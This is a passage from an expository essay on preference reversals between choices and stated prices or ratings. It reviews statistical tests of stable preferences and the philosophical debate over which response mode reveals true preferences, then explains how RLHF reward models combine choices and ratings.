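| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | If C is larger, V is at least C/2 or 2C − 1, whichever is lower (and the reverse if V is larger) | Two thirds |
| The same, with symmetric preferences | C and V are on the same side of 50% | One half |

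O'Donoghue and colleagues call these regions attainable sets. Three experiments from earlier sections show how much the assumptions matter. The P-bet or the sooner payment counts as the safer option.

| | C | V | Symmetric noise | Noise unrelated to preferences | Symmetric preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grether and Plott, real play | 36% | 18% | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Berg and colleagues, new experiment with imagined bets | 67% | 40% | Inside | Inside | Outside |
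| Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, delayed payments | 74% | 25% | Barely inside | Outside | Outside |

The results of the experiment that persuaded many economists to take reversals seriously are compatible with stable preferences, even under the strictest assumptions. This explanation requires that most participants preferred the $-bet but made many more mistakes when choosing than when pricing.

But Grether and Plott's figures combine six pairs of bets, which can create apparent violations or hide real ones. Suppose 90% of people choose the P-bet in one pair and 60% price it higher, while in another pair 30% choose it and 10% price it higher. Each pair satisfies the strictest rule, but the averages, 60% choosing the P-bet and 35% pricing it higher, violate it. O'Donoghue and colleagues treat such combined figures as one experiment because the original studies do not report the pairs separately.

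### Why equal shares are the wrong test

Researchers have usually tested for stable preferences by checking whether the shares C and V are equal. But if one response mode is noisier than the other, they should usually differ even when preferences are stable.

Suppose the values that people in a group place on a bet are normally distributed, with a mean of $4 and a standard deviation of $1. The noise is also normal, with a standard deviation of $2 when people choose and $0.50 when they state a value. The experimenter pairs the bet with one of three sure amounts.

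| Sure amount | Choose the money | Value the bet below that amount |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 33% | 19% |
| $4 | 50% | 50% |
| $5 | 67% | 81% |

People seem more cautious when choosing if the amount is $3, but more cautious when stating values if it is $5. Each person's preferences are the same in both tasks, so the apparent difference in caution comes entirely from noise and the experimenter's choice of amount.

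O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If preferences are symmetric with a single peak, and one response mode is consistently noisier, the shares are equal only when the sure amount matches the group's average value. Experimenters rarely know that value in advance. Equal shares at any other amount would be evidence against the model.

### Testing hundreds of experiments

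O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to two collections of experiments. The first started with Lu's *Magnitude Effects in Preference Reversals* (2026), a meta-analysis containing 462 experiments from 54 studies for which both shares could be calculated. A research assistant checked the original studies, confirmed the numbers for 33, corrected them for nine, and dropped the other 12 because too little information had been published. This left 314 experiments, and O'Donoghue and colleagues added nine that compared single choices with price lists, for a total of 323.

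The other collection has 424 experiments from two studies that O'Donoghue and Sprenger had run with McGranaghan, Nielsen and Somerville on other violations of expected utility theory. In these studies, the same people made choices and gave valuations on price lists. Each experiment had 161 participants on average.

C was larger than V in 72% of the first collection and 80% of the second. The next table shows how many results fell outside each region, and how many were far enough outside to reject the assumptions at the 5% level.

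| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Outside, of 323 | Rejected, of 323 | Outside, of 424 | Rejected, of 424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical noise, so C = V | – | 67% | – | 55% |
| Symmetric noise | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% | 4% | 0.5% |
| The same, with symmetric preferences | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |

Even under the strictest assumptions, 80% to 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. This is weaker support than it may seem. With about 100 participants, as is typical in the first collection, the strictest test can reject stable preferences only if at least 58% of people choose one option and at least 58% value the other more highly. Many pairs of bets divide people's choices roughly evenly, so they cannot fail the test whatever prices people give.

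For example, in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, C was 51.0% and V was 11.6%. This pair falls just outside the strictest region, but 51.0% is too close to half to reject stable preferences.

The test also puts no limit on how noisy choices can be, so a result inside the permitted region shows only that some amount of noise could explain it. Researchers still need to check whether people's choices are that noisy.

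### Linking each person's choices and valuations

The 424 experiments allow better tests because they record both what each person chose and what value she stated. O'Donoghue and colleagues used average valuations to estimate how good the safer option had to be for the group, on average, to prefer it. As we would expect if preferences are stable, people chose the safer option 64.5% of the time when it was better than this threshold and 36.4% of the time when it was worse.

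About 70% of these observations came from comparisons in which the safer option was worse than the average valuation implied. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that choices are noisier than valuations. If so, C would often be larger than V in such comparisons even if preferences were stable, as in the $3 row of the example. So the larger C in 80% of the experiments is poor evidence that choosing makes people more cautious.

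Another test uses people whose own valuation roughly matched the alternative they were offered. Because a stated value is noisy, even these people shouldn't necessarily choose each option half the time. In the group from the example, someone who values the bet at $5 has probably overstated its worth to her, because most people value it at less. Our best estimate of its true worth to her is $4.80, so she should be somewhat more likely to take $5 than to keep the bet. By the same reasoning, someone who states $3 should be somewhat less likely to take $3 than to keep the bet.

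O'Donoghue and colleagues found 3,280 observations in which the person's valuation was within one row of the amount in the choice. When the safer option was better than average valuations implied, people chose it 63.4% of the time, in line with the prediction. When it was worse, they chose it 55.1% of the time, although the prediction was less than half.

### Estimating two average preferences

For their most powerful test, O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that people's preferences and both kinds of noise follow normal distributions. This lets them estimate the average value behind choices, μ_c, separately from the average value behind valuations, μ_v. To do this, they sort the experiments into 84 groupings, each with one valuation task and four or six different choices. Each grouping has 815 people on average.

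In one version of the test, the chance that a person chooses the safer option is

Φ(α + β₁(y − average valuation) + β₂(y − own valuation)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The difference μ_v − μ_c equals α/(β₁ + β₂). If average preferences are stable, α is zero, so a person whose own valuation and the average valuation both equal y should choose each option half the time.

This version rejects stable average preferences in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%). A version that estimates all the averages and spreads together rejects them in 69 (82%). The test based on C and V rejected them in only 12% of the same experiments, mostly because those two shares provide little information.

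Overall, the differences had no consistent direction. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of the groupings in the first version and 48% in the second. But the direction depended on what people were comparing. The last column shows the average estimated chance that a person would choose the safer option when stable preferences predict 50%.

| Comparison | Groupings | Chance of choosing the safer option |
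|---|---|---|
| Sure amount and a bet with two outcomes | 14 | 63% |
| Sure amount and a bet with three outcomes | 20 | 42% |
| Two bets, each with two outcomes | 50 | 54% |

The result for bets with three outcomes deserves some caution, because choices involving these bets hardly responded to the size of the prizes. The estimated standard deviation of the values behind those choices was about $51, compared with $15 for valuations, and that much variation makes the average value hard to estimate.

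Choices also tended to be more cautious than valuations when the chance of winning was low, and less so when it was high. This resembles the overpricing of $-bets, although in most of these groupings people stated how large a bet's prize would have to be instead of pricing the bet.

### What a rejection leaves open

A difference between μ_c and μ_v has at least three possible explanations. People may construct different values when they choose and when they state a value. They may have one latent utility but report it with a response-mode bias, which the test assumes is absent. Or their preferences may be stable and their answers unbiased, but another of the test's assumptions is false.

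At least one assumption, that the distributions are symmetric, looks doubtful. If they were symmetric, the median valuation would be close to the average, but across the 424 experiments the two differed by $2.77. Most of the rejections may still reflect real differences between the response modes, but the test cannot show how many do.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also construct an example in which a reasonable assumption about stable preferences leads to a false rejection. People compare a sure $12 with a 30% chance of $100. Each person values z dollars at z raised to the power 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7, with a quarter of people at each power. Noise either adds a fixed amount to the difference in utility or subtracts it, with equal probability. The amount is 0.5 when people choose and 1.5 when they state values.

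| Power | Utility of $12 minus utility of the bet | Chance of choosing $12 | Chance of valuing $12 more highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.31 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | −1.84 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The noise is symmetric, and so are the four powers around their average of 0.5. But the differences in utility are not symmetric, so the group falls outside the strictest region even though each person has a single stable utility.

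### Evidence that would shift the balance

If researchers asked each person the same questions repeatedly, they could apply the same-side rule to individuals and would no longer need most assumptions about the population. Someone equally likely to choose either bet has a 1 in 256 chance of choosing the P-bet eight times in a row, so eight such choices are strong evidence that a person tends to choose the P-bet. Four valuations are weaker evidence, because someone whose prices are equally likely to favour either bet has a 1 in 16 chance of pricing the $-bet higher all four times.

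More repetitions would help if people answered afresh each time instead of remembering their earlier answers. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee that spread up to 14 repetitions over several weeks. One participant always refused a bet when its prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. Between those amounts, his acceptance rate rose with the prize from 7% to 93%. Data this detailed would show how noisy choices are, but a reversal that survives repetition could still come from either a steady bias or two constructed values.

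Experimenters can measure a bias directly by using options with known values, as they did for selling prices with the $2 card. They could have people price cards worth many different amounts, fit a formula to their errors, and use it to correct the same people's prices for bets. If the corrected prices agreed with their choices, a response-mode bias would be a good explanation for the reversals. If people priced the cards accurately but still reversed on bets, constructed preferences would become more plausible, although the bias might arise only when there is risk.

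A bias is also more credible if researchers predict it before they see the answers. Shubatt and Yang have made the best attempt at this so far. Other researchers had already found that the usual reversals between bets disappear when people answer in probabilities instead of money, so that finding could have influenced their model. But Shubatt and Yang also predicted that reversals between delayed payments would disappear if people answered in delays, and that the usual pattern of discounting would reverse. They list both predictions as new, and their experiments supported them.

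Shubatt and Yang also measured how much possible behaviour their model rules out. The model explains over 90% of the predictable variation in choices between bets and between delayed payments, while ruling out more behaviour than the leading models do. This measure helps guard against accepting a theory that succeeds only because it can fit anything. Applying it to choices and valuations together would bear more directly on preference reversals, because an unrestricted bias could go unnoticed there.

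Successful predictions favour a latent utility only if construction theorists would have predicted something else. Scale compatibility also predicts that the response mode will affect the direction of reversals, so finding that effect would not by itself favour a latent utility. A more decisive test would have both sides predict the size of the effect for each option, using only people's answers about other options.

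The strongest evidence for a latent utility would be a single correction for bias that works across tasks. Researchers could estimate each person's utility and biases from choices and prices for one set of bets, then predict the same person's choices, prices and ratings for another set. They would need to reward people for stating accurate amounts. Loomes and Pogrebna point out that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman paid participants according to which bet they had priced higher, so only the order of the prices mattered. Those prices are therefore a poor basis for estimating the size of the bias in dollars.

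Evidence on whether such a correction could work is mixed. Collins and James found almost no relation between the risk attitudes estimated from a person's choices and those estimated from the same person's prices. O'Donoghue and colleagues found a clearer connection. Across the middle half of their groupings, the lower bound on the correlation between the values behind choices and valuations ranged from 0.31 to 0.42. Noise lowers these figures, so the true correlations could be much higher, but fully stable preferences would require a correlation of 1.

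### Stable rules and stable bias

Even a perfect correction might not settle the dispute. In the example from the section on constructed preferences, people put a weight of 0.6 on the chance of winning when choosing and 0.4 when pricing, and put the remaining weight on the prize.

| | Value when choosing | Value when pricing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 6.2 | 4.8 | −1.4 |
| $-bet | 4.8 | 6.2 | +1.4 |

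A construction theorist would say that people follow a stable rule in each response mode, and that the rules use different weights. A defender of latent utility could say that choices reveal the true values, and that pricing adds a bias equal to 0.2 times the difference between a bet's score for its prize and its score for its chance. Both descriptions give the same values for every possible bet, so no data on choices and prices could separate them.

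The defender could also assume that prices reflect the true values and choices are biased, or that the true weights are equal. With equal weights, both bets are worth 5.5, and each response mode distorts their values by 0.7 in opposite directions. The data are the same under all three assumptions, but the person truly prefers the P-bet if choices are accurate, prefers the $-bet if prices are accurate, and is indifferent if the true weights are equal.

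Evidence about mental processes can rule out particular explanations of the distortion, but it may not settle whether a true value is being distorted. Composto and colleagues contrast query theory with prospect theory, which describes many of the same effects without claiming to describe how people think. But someone who believes in a latent utility could accept query theory as an explanation of why people's reports of it are biased.

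If a latent utility exists, people's choices, prices and ratings should converge as researchers reduce the distortions in each response mode. If people instead construct their preferences, the response modes could keep producing different values however carefully people answer.

To test whether preference reversals are errors around true values, researchers would have to decide what counts as a distortion before they knew which changes made the answers agree. They might agree to clear up misunderstandings of the payment rule, give people more time, and vary the order in which they see prizes and probabilities. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the pricing task until it matched people's choices, which would show only that they could make the two tasks agree.

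## Whether choice should be the standard for judging ratings and prices

Researchers who call $-bets overpriced treat choices as the standard for judging prices. Machine learning researchers who train systems on human judgements also ask people to choose between two answers by default. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether choices should be trusted in this way.

### The case for choice

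Some economists define preference as choice. In revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, a woman prefers the P-bet to the $-bet if she takes the P-bet when she could have either. Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) distinguishes two versions of this idea. In one, choices are evidence of a person's true aims. In the other, which the paper adopts, choices should guide judgements about a person's welfare simply because that person made them.

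This definition favours choosing over pricing less than it seems to. Someone who states a price under the BDM mechanism is also making a choice, because her price commits her to selling at some offers and keeping the bet at others. A price list consists entirely of choices. The definition rules out ratings, imaginary prices and imaginary choices, because they commit nobody to anything. It doesn't settle whether one choice between two bets should take precedence over many choices between each bet and money.

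Taken literally, the definition also misdescribes the students who sold the $2 card. A student who asked $5 would have kept the card when offered $3, which under the definition reveals a preference for less money. Cason and Plott conclude that we should not interpret choices as revealing preferences without qualification.

Another argument for using choice as the standard is that choices have consequences. Buying is a choice, so people's choices are the obvious evidence for predicting what they will buy. But selling prices have consequences too, as when someone decides what to accept for her house. The argument therefore supports asking people the question that most resembles the decision we care about, which will sometimes be about price.

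A better argument is that choices are easy to understand and to reward. People who receive whichever bet they pick have no payment rule to misread and gain nothing by answering falsely. By contrast, when students had to state a price, most mispriced the $2 card.

Choices between two options do not always produce a consistent ranking. Bernheim and Rangel consider relying on such choices because people may process information best when the decision is straightforward. But they point out that these choices can form a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Many of Li and Loomes's participants seem to have had such circular preferences.

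Finally, valuations are distorted in known ways. For example, people misunderstand the payment rule, and their answers tend toward the middle of the scale. These are good reasons to distrust prices, but they don't show that choices are accurate. Except in experiments with objects of known value, researchers have mostly detected errors in prices by comparing them with choices, which assumes that the choices were right.

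### One choice against a list of choices

In *Eliciting risk preferences using choice lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) treat a single choice as the benchmark for judging price lists and similar tables. In an earlier version of the paper, they call it the "gold standard" for revealing preferences. They recruited 571 online workers, who earned $1 for taking part and up to $4 more depending on their decisions and chance.

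Some people chose between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. Others saw the same choice as the eleventh row of a 26-row list, in which the chance of winning $4 fell from 100% to 50% while the alternative stayed a sure $3. The experimenters paid list users for a randomly drawn row. A second question halved the chances, offering a 50% chance of $3 or a 40% chance of $4. Some people answered one question and some answered both. The table shows how many chose the riskier option.

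| | Outside a list | As one row of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $3, or an 80% chance of $4 | 23% | 45% |
| 50% chance of $3, or a 40% chance of $4 | 30% | 38% |

The list nearly doubled risk-taking when the safer option was certain. The smaller difference in the second row of the table could easily be due to chance.

Freeman and colleagues explain this by the certainty effect, people's tendency to be especially cautious when they can have something for sure. In a list with only two rows, a woman might prefer a 90% chance of $4 to a sure $3, but prefer the $3 to an 80% chance of $4. Once she picks the 90% chance in the first row, she has at least a 5% chance of ending up with nothing, because the experimenter might draw that row and she might lose. Picking the $3 in the second row no longer guarantees her any money, so she may as well gamble there too. This applies Karni and Safra's argument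 about the BDM mechanism.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Of the 42 people who made both choices outside a list, eight showed the certainty effect and four showed the opposite pattern. It is also not certain that the list mattered more when one option was sure. The two effects differ by 14 percentage points, which is only about twice the standard error of the difference, by a rough calculation from the group sizes.

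A tendency to switch near the middle of the list could also have increased risk-taking. Freeman and colleagues checked for this by excluding the 32 people who switched exactly in the middle, and 39% of the others still chose the gamble in the eleventh row. But that check would miss people who shifted their switch point toward the middle without reaching it.

Noise could also explain these results. The share choosing the safer option fell from 77% to 55% for the first question and from 70% to 62% for the second. Both shares moved toward one half without crossing it, so under the same-side rule they are compatible with stable preferences. For noise to explain the shifts, however, lists would have to be noisier than separate choices, and O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that choices are noisier than valuations.

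The experiment shows that a list can change people's answers, but not that the answers outside the list are the true ones. Freeman and colleagues count a method as accurate if it gives the same ranking as a single choice, so a single choice is accurate by definition. Someone who thinks people are too attracted to certainty could argue that the list corrected a mistake. In the first list, the typical person switched when the chance of winning $4 was about 85%. In the second, where all the chances were half as large, the typical person switched at between 43% and 44%, which is very close to half the first figure, as expected utility theory predicts.

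Freeman and colleagues recommend that experimenters who use lists also have a separate group make a single choice. This is useful even to someone who doubts that the single choice is the right benchmark, because it measures how much the two methods' results differ.

### The case against choice

Choices have their own distortions. When people choose, they may give too much weight to the most important attribute, which psychologists call the prominence effect. They may also rely on a shortcut, such as avoiding any option that might leave them with nothing.

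Choices also respond to framing. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler offered students coffee mugs. One group chose between a mug and various sums of money. The other group first received a mug and then chose whether to sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Both values came from choices, so ranking choices above prices cannot settle which value is right.

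Infante and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Read and van Leeuwen had workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Infante and colleagues point out that calling these differences irrational does not establish which choice was the mistake.

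A single choice also gives little information, because it shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose one resident would pay $50 to keep a park and another would pay $2 to replace it with parking spaces. If each chooses between the two options, the result is a tie. A list with 26 rows and a single switching point allows 27 different answers, while a choice allows two. Researchers can estimate the strength of preferences from many choices, but Loomes and Pogrebna needed 36 choices from each person to value one bet in their first experiment.

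Choice seems to be the better standard when people are likely to misunderstand the pricing task and we only need to know which option they prefer. This reason is practical, and it may not apply when people understand the task or when the size of a preference matters.

### Why choosing something is not the same as preferring it

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Foo​ls* (1977) that people sometimes act out of commitment, choosing what they expect to be worse for themselves because they think they should. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he described a guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would take an apple if there were two. Her choices look inconsistent if the options are described only as an apple and no apple, although she may have liked the apple equally both times.

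In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. Similarly, someone may choose the P-bet because she misjudges a 19% chance of winning. Her choice would then be poor evidence of which bet she would prefer if she understood the odds.

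These arguments show that a choice is evidence of a preference but can be misleading. They don't show that prices or ratings are better evidence, because false beliefs can affect them too. Sen's polite guest is also a poor model for most reversals, since choosing between two bets in a laboratory seldom involves manners or duty.

An alternative to using choice as the standard is to ask which option people expect to make them better off. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues did this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). People's hypothetical choices usually matched their predictions of their own well-being, but with systematic exceptions. Expected effects on other factors, such as sense of purpose, family happiness and social status, helped explain people's choices even after accounting for predicted well-being.

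For a 2014 paper, the same researchers surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The trade-offs implied by these rankings, for example between prestige and other features, differed substantially from those implied by the students' predictions of their well-being. This is valuable evidence because the rankings helped determine where the students would spend the next few years.

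The students may have neglected their own well-being, or they may have cared about other things too. A prediction of well-being is itself a kind of rating, so it is not a neutral standard for comparing ratings with choices. Infante and colleagues also note that people's judgments of how satisfied they are with their lives can depend on what they happen to be thinking about. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties, and prefers to define welfare by choice.

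### Ranking only what no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to base welfare on choices that conflict. They describe each situation by a set X of available options and by an ancillary condition d, a circumstance that may affect what people choose but that a planner would not count as relevant to their welfare. The order of the options on a page is one example, and the response mode could be another. The analyst decides which situations to admit as evidence. Option x then ranks above option y, written

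x P* y,

if the person never chooses y in any admitted situation where x is also available.

This relation cannot form a cycle if the admitted situations include every finite set of options. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, and someone could have any of the three. She would not choose B, because A is available, or C, because B is available, or A, because C is available. But she must choose one of them, so at least one of the rankings is false.

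A preference reversal can leave two bets unranked. Suppose a woman faces the same pair in two situations.

| Available options | What she has to do | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet and $-bet | Choose one | P-bet |
| P-bet and $-bet | Price both, then play the one she priced higher | $-bet |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used a task like the second one with some of their students. If the analyst counts the woman's choices in both situations, she has chosen each bet when the other was available, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. A planner who must give her one of the bets can't use the criterion to decide which.

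The result is different with the BDM mechanism. When the woman asks $6 for the $-bet, she commits to keeping it if the offer is $5. If she would take $5 over the $-bet in a direct choice, then the $-bet and $5 are unranked. But pricing never lets her take the $-bet instead of the P-bet. She took the P-bet the only time she could have had either, so the P-bet ranks higher. A weakness of the criterion is that a detail of the payment rule can decide whether two bets are ranked, even though the woman may have had the same thoughts while pricing them under either rule.

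The criterion is more informative about sums of money. For someone whose values match the averages in Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, the $-bet is worth £6.55 in her choices and £18.32 when she states a value. By this criterion, she is better off with the bet than with £6, and better off with £19 than with the bet, but the criterion does not rank the bet against £12. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as a person's inconsistencies shrink, such gaps close and the criterion approaches the standard one.

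The analyst can rank more options by excluding situations in which people misperceived what was available. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, see no traffic, and step in front of a car coming from the right, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. An analyst could likewise exclude BDM prices from people who fail to ask $2 for the $2 card. The reversals of people who understand the task would remain.

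Bernheim and Rangel also warn against following the most common answer. If two kinds of valuation favour the $-bet and choices favour the P-bet, the majority does not settle which bet is better, because researchers could always change the count by inventing more kinds of valuation. People might also think most clearly in an uncommon situation.

### Looking for the choice without the mistake

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had not made a mistake, an approach that Hausman calls preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the approach, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

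The method works well when we can identify the better option without asking about anyone's tastes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has probably made a mistake. The $2 card is a similar case. They see no comparable standard for judging choices between a mug and money, or between an apple and a chocolate bar.

In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that purification, the attempt to recover the preferences people would have if they reasoned without error, treats each person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that causes errors. They give three reasons to doubt that such preferences exist. First, psychologists can explain why choices change with the context without mentioning true preferences. If a prominent display makes people give more weight to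 taste, calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Second, purification needs an account of correct reasoning, and its defenders do not provide one. Third, correct reasoning might not lead to a single ranking, in which case an inconsistency need not involve any error.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions these objections and distinguishes his position from the one they apply to. He regards preferences as judgements that usually provide useful information about well-being but, as Infante and colleagues acknowledge, he does not think that well-being consists in satisfying them.

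Hausman suggests that experimenters could look for true preferences by presenting options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that preference reversals show why this is difficult, because neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased.

Hausman also discusses a man called Joe, who buys cake in a cafeteria although he generally cares about his health and regrets eating sweets. Hausman thinks we can infer that Joe really prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may also value small pleasures. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might have regretted being unable to buy it. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self would not help, because his answer could depend on where we asked him.

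*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification differently, by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purification requires only that preferences fit together, we don't have to imagine an inner agent who reasons perfectly.

This avoids one objection but does not help much with reversals. Someone who chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher could become consistent either by lowering her price for the $-bet or by choosing the $-bet instead, so we cannot use consistency alone to decide which answer to correct.

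### Letting people revise their answers

Researchers could show people their inconsistent answers and let them correct whichever they like. A few experiments have tried something similar, with mixed results.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the independence axiom. Most of those who had violated it kept their original answers. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow before having them choose between lotteries. Many changed their choices when they saw that they had broken a rule they wanted to follow. Endorsing a rule beforehand may make people more willing to revise, so the order of the steps could affect which answer they keep.

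Freeman and colleagues also asked 217 people to make imaginary choices on separate screens, used the answers to fill in a list, and then let people change the list before one row determined their payment. Among those who switched only once in each list, 29% of people with one list and 43% of people with two changed at least one answer. About two-thirds of the changes were toward the safer option. But people still took the 80% chance of $4 significantly more often than those who answered outside a list, so revision did not bring their choices to the supposed benchmark. The changes may also have had more to do with payment than with reflection, since only the revised answers could earn money.

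People in these experiments were not asked to reconcile a choice with a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students to do this in 1971, but an experimenter was pressing them to change their answers. People in money pump experiments kept their choices and lowered their prices for $-bets more often than the reverse, but they may have done so only to stop losing money.

Bernheim and Rangel object more generally that asking people which of their answers should count is just another choice, made in another situation, and the result may depend on how we ask. The same doubt would apply if we asked them to choose between their original and revised answers. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, admitting the revised answers as further evidence could reduce the number of options that can be compared but not increase it, unless the analyst also threw out the originals.

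Researchers could test how serious this problem is for preference reversals by showing people their choice and their two prices side by side, randomly varying which appears first, and letting them change any answer or none. They could repeat the exercise a few weeks later. If people nearly always kept their choices and changed their prices, regardless of the order, that would be a good reason to treat choices as the standard. If people tended to keep whichever answer they saw first, revision would be another response mode with its own bias.

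## How reward learners combine choices and ratings, and how often the answers conflict

A reward learner is a system that infers a numerical reward from human feedback and then optimises it. Designers who collect both choices and ratings must decide what to do when they conflict. They usually treat every answer as a noisy measurement of a single reward, rather than trusting one response mode over the other. This is the hypothesis that preferences are stable and that the response mode doesn't bias the answers.

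*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers use human choices to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In one example, the question is who is president of South Africa, and the annotator preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that this might have changed, to one that said only "Jacob Zuma". Liu and colleagues describe such feedback as "partial observations of an underlying utility function".

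### One reward behind every answer

Let r(x) be the reward of answer x. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person chooses x over y as

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If answer x's reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, people choose x 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88% of the time. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so we can learn from choices how far apart two answers are, but not whether either is good.

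A simple model of ratings adds normally distributed noise to the reward:

rating = a + b·r(x) + noise,

where a and b convert rewards into points on the rating scale. Since people usually have to give whole numbers, a threshold model is often more realistic. The person has a noisy impression of the answer and reports the band it falls into. If c₄ is the boundary between a 4 and a 5, and s is the standard deviation of the noise, she gives a rating of 4 or less with probability Φ((c₄ − r(x))/s).

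Stated prices could enter the model the same way, as g(r(x)) plus noise, where g converts reward into dollars. None of the studies described below trains a reward on stated prices.

To combine the answers, the designer multiplies their probabilities:

likelihood of r = (probability of all the choices) × (probability of all the ratings) × (probability of all the prices).

The learner then searches for the rewards that maximize this product, sometimes after adding a prior belief about which rewards are plausible.

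This calculation assumes r(x) is the same in every term. If people form one value when they choose and another when they rate, the formula will still produce a single r, even though no single r is correct.

It also assumes that errors are independent once we know the reward. An annotator who misses a factual mistake in an answer will probably miss it both when comparing the answer and when rating it, so her two judgements contain less evidence than the formula counts. The stated values in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment have the same problem, because if they were errors, each person made them consistently.

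Finally, the designer has to know how the scales are related. She can estimate a and b from answers that people have both compared and rated, but only if a and b are the same for all of them. If each answer had its own a and b, the model could fit any conflict between choices and ratings, just as it could with an unrestricted bias.

Under these assumptions, the same-side rule applies, so choices and ratings should usually favour the same answer. People who consistently reverse their preferences break this rule.

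### What the formula does with a conflict

Suppose annotators choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, but rate B one unit of reward higher on average. The choices alone imply that A is better by one unit. The table shows the estimate that maximises the joint likelihood if the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 2 units.

| Pairs of ratings added to the 100 choices | Estimated r(A) − r(B) | Predicted share choosing A |
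|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 73% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 100 | −0.04 | 49% |
| 200 | −0.36 | 41% |

Which answer scores higher depends on how many choices and how many ratings the designer collected. More data would not help, because with 1,000 choices and 1,000 pairs of ratings the estimate would still be −0.04, with a smaller margin of error. The learner would assign a high probability to the two answers being about equally good, although neither the choices nor the ratings support this.

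### Treating all feedback as choice

Researchers had combined particular kinds of feedback before anyone proposed a general formula. Ye and Doermann, for example, combined ratings with comparisons of image quality in 2014. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave the general version. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when the person never sees the options listed. The probability that she picks option c is

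exp(β·r(c)) / (sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over all the options c′),

where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Jeon and colleagues treat nine kinds of feedback from earlier work as choices between alternatives. For example, a person who demonstrates a task chooses one path out of all those she could have shown, and a person who switches a robot off chooses for it to stop there rather than carry on. The nine kinds do not include stated prices, and the closest to a rating is a simple reward or punishment. Studies had found that people reward and punish robots according to how well the robots do relative to expectations, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a reward as a choice of what the robot did over what the person expected it to do, rather than taking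 it literally.

If the answers are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply these probabilities across every type of feedback. Each type can have its own β, so the formula allows ratings to be noisier than choices. Like O'Donoghue and colleagues' tests, the formula has no term for bias.

Jeon and colleagues also point out that when people can give several kinds of feedback, a robot can learn something from which kind they choose. Someone who switches the robot off instead of correcting it probably thinks a correction would not be enough. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model of the person could lead a robot to infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

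### Combining comparisons with ratings

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, apply a similar idea to ratings by treating each rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item with reward θ₀, which the model also estimates. For a simple like or dislike, the probability of a like rises with r(x) − θ₀, just as the probability of choosing x over y rises with r(x) − r(y). They prove that the method has some basic sensible properties, for example that raising one rating of an item never lowers the item's estimated reward relative to θ₀.

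The method was tested on computer-generated answers about 100 items with known scores. When a comparison cost as much as a rating, using only comparisons worked slightly better than using only ratings or an even mixture of the two.

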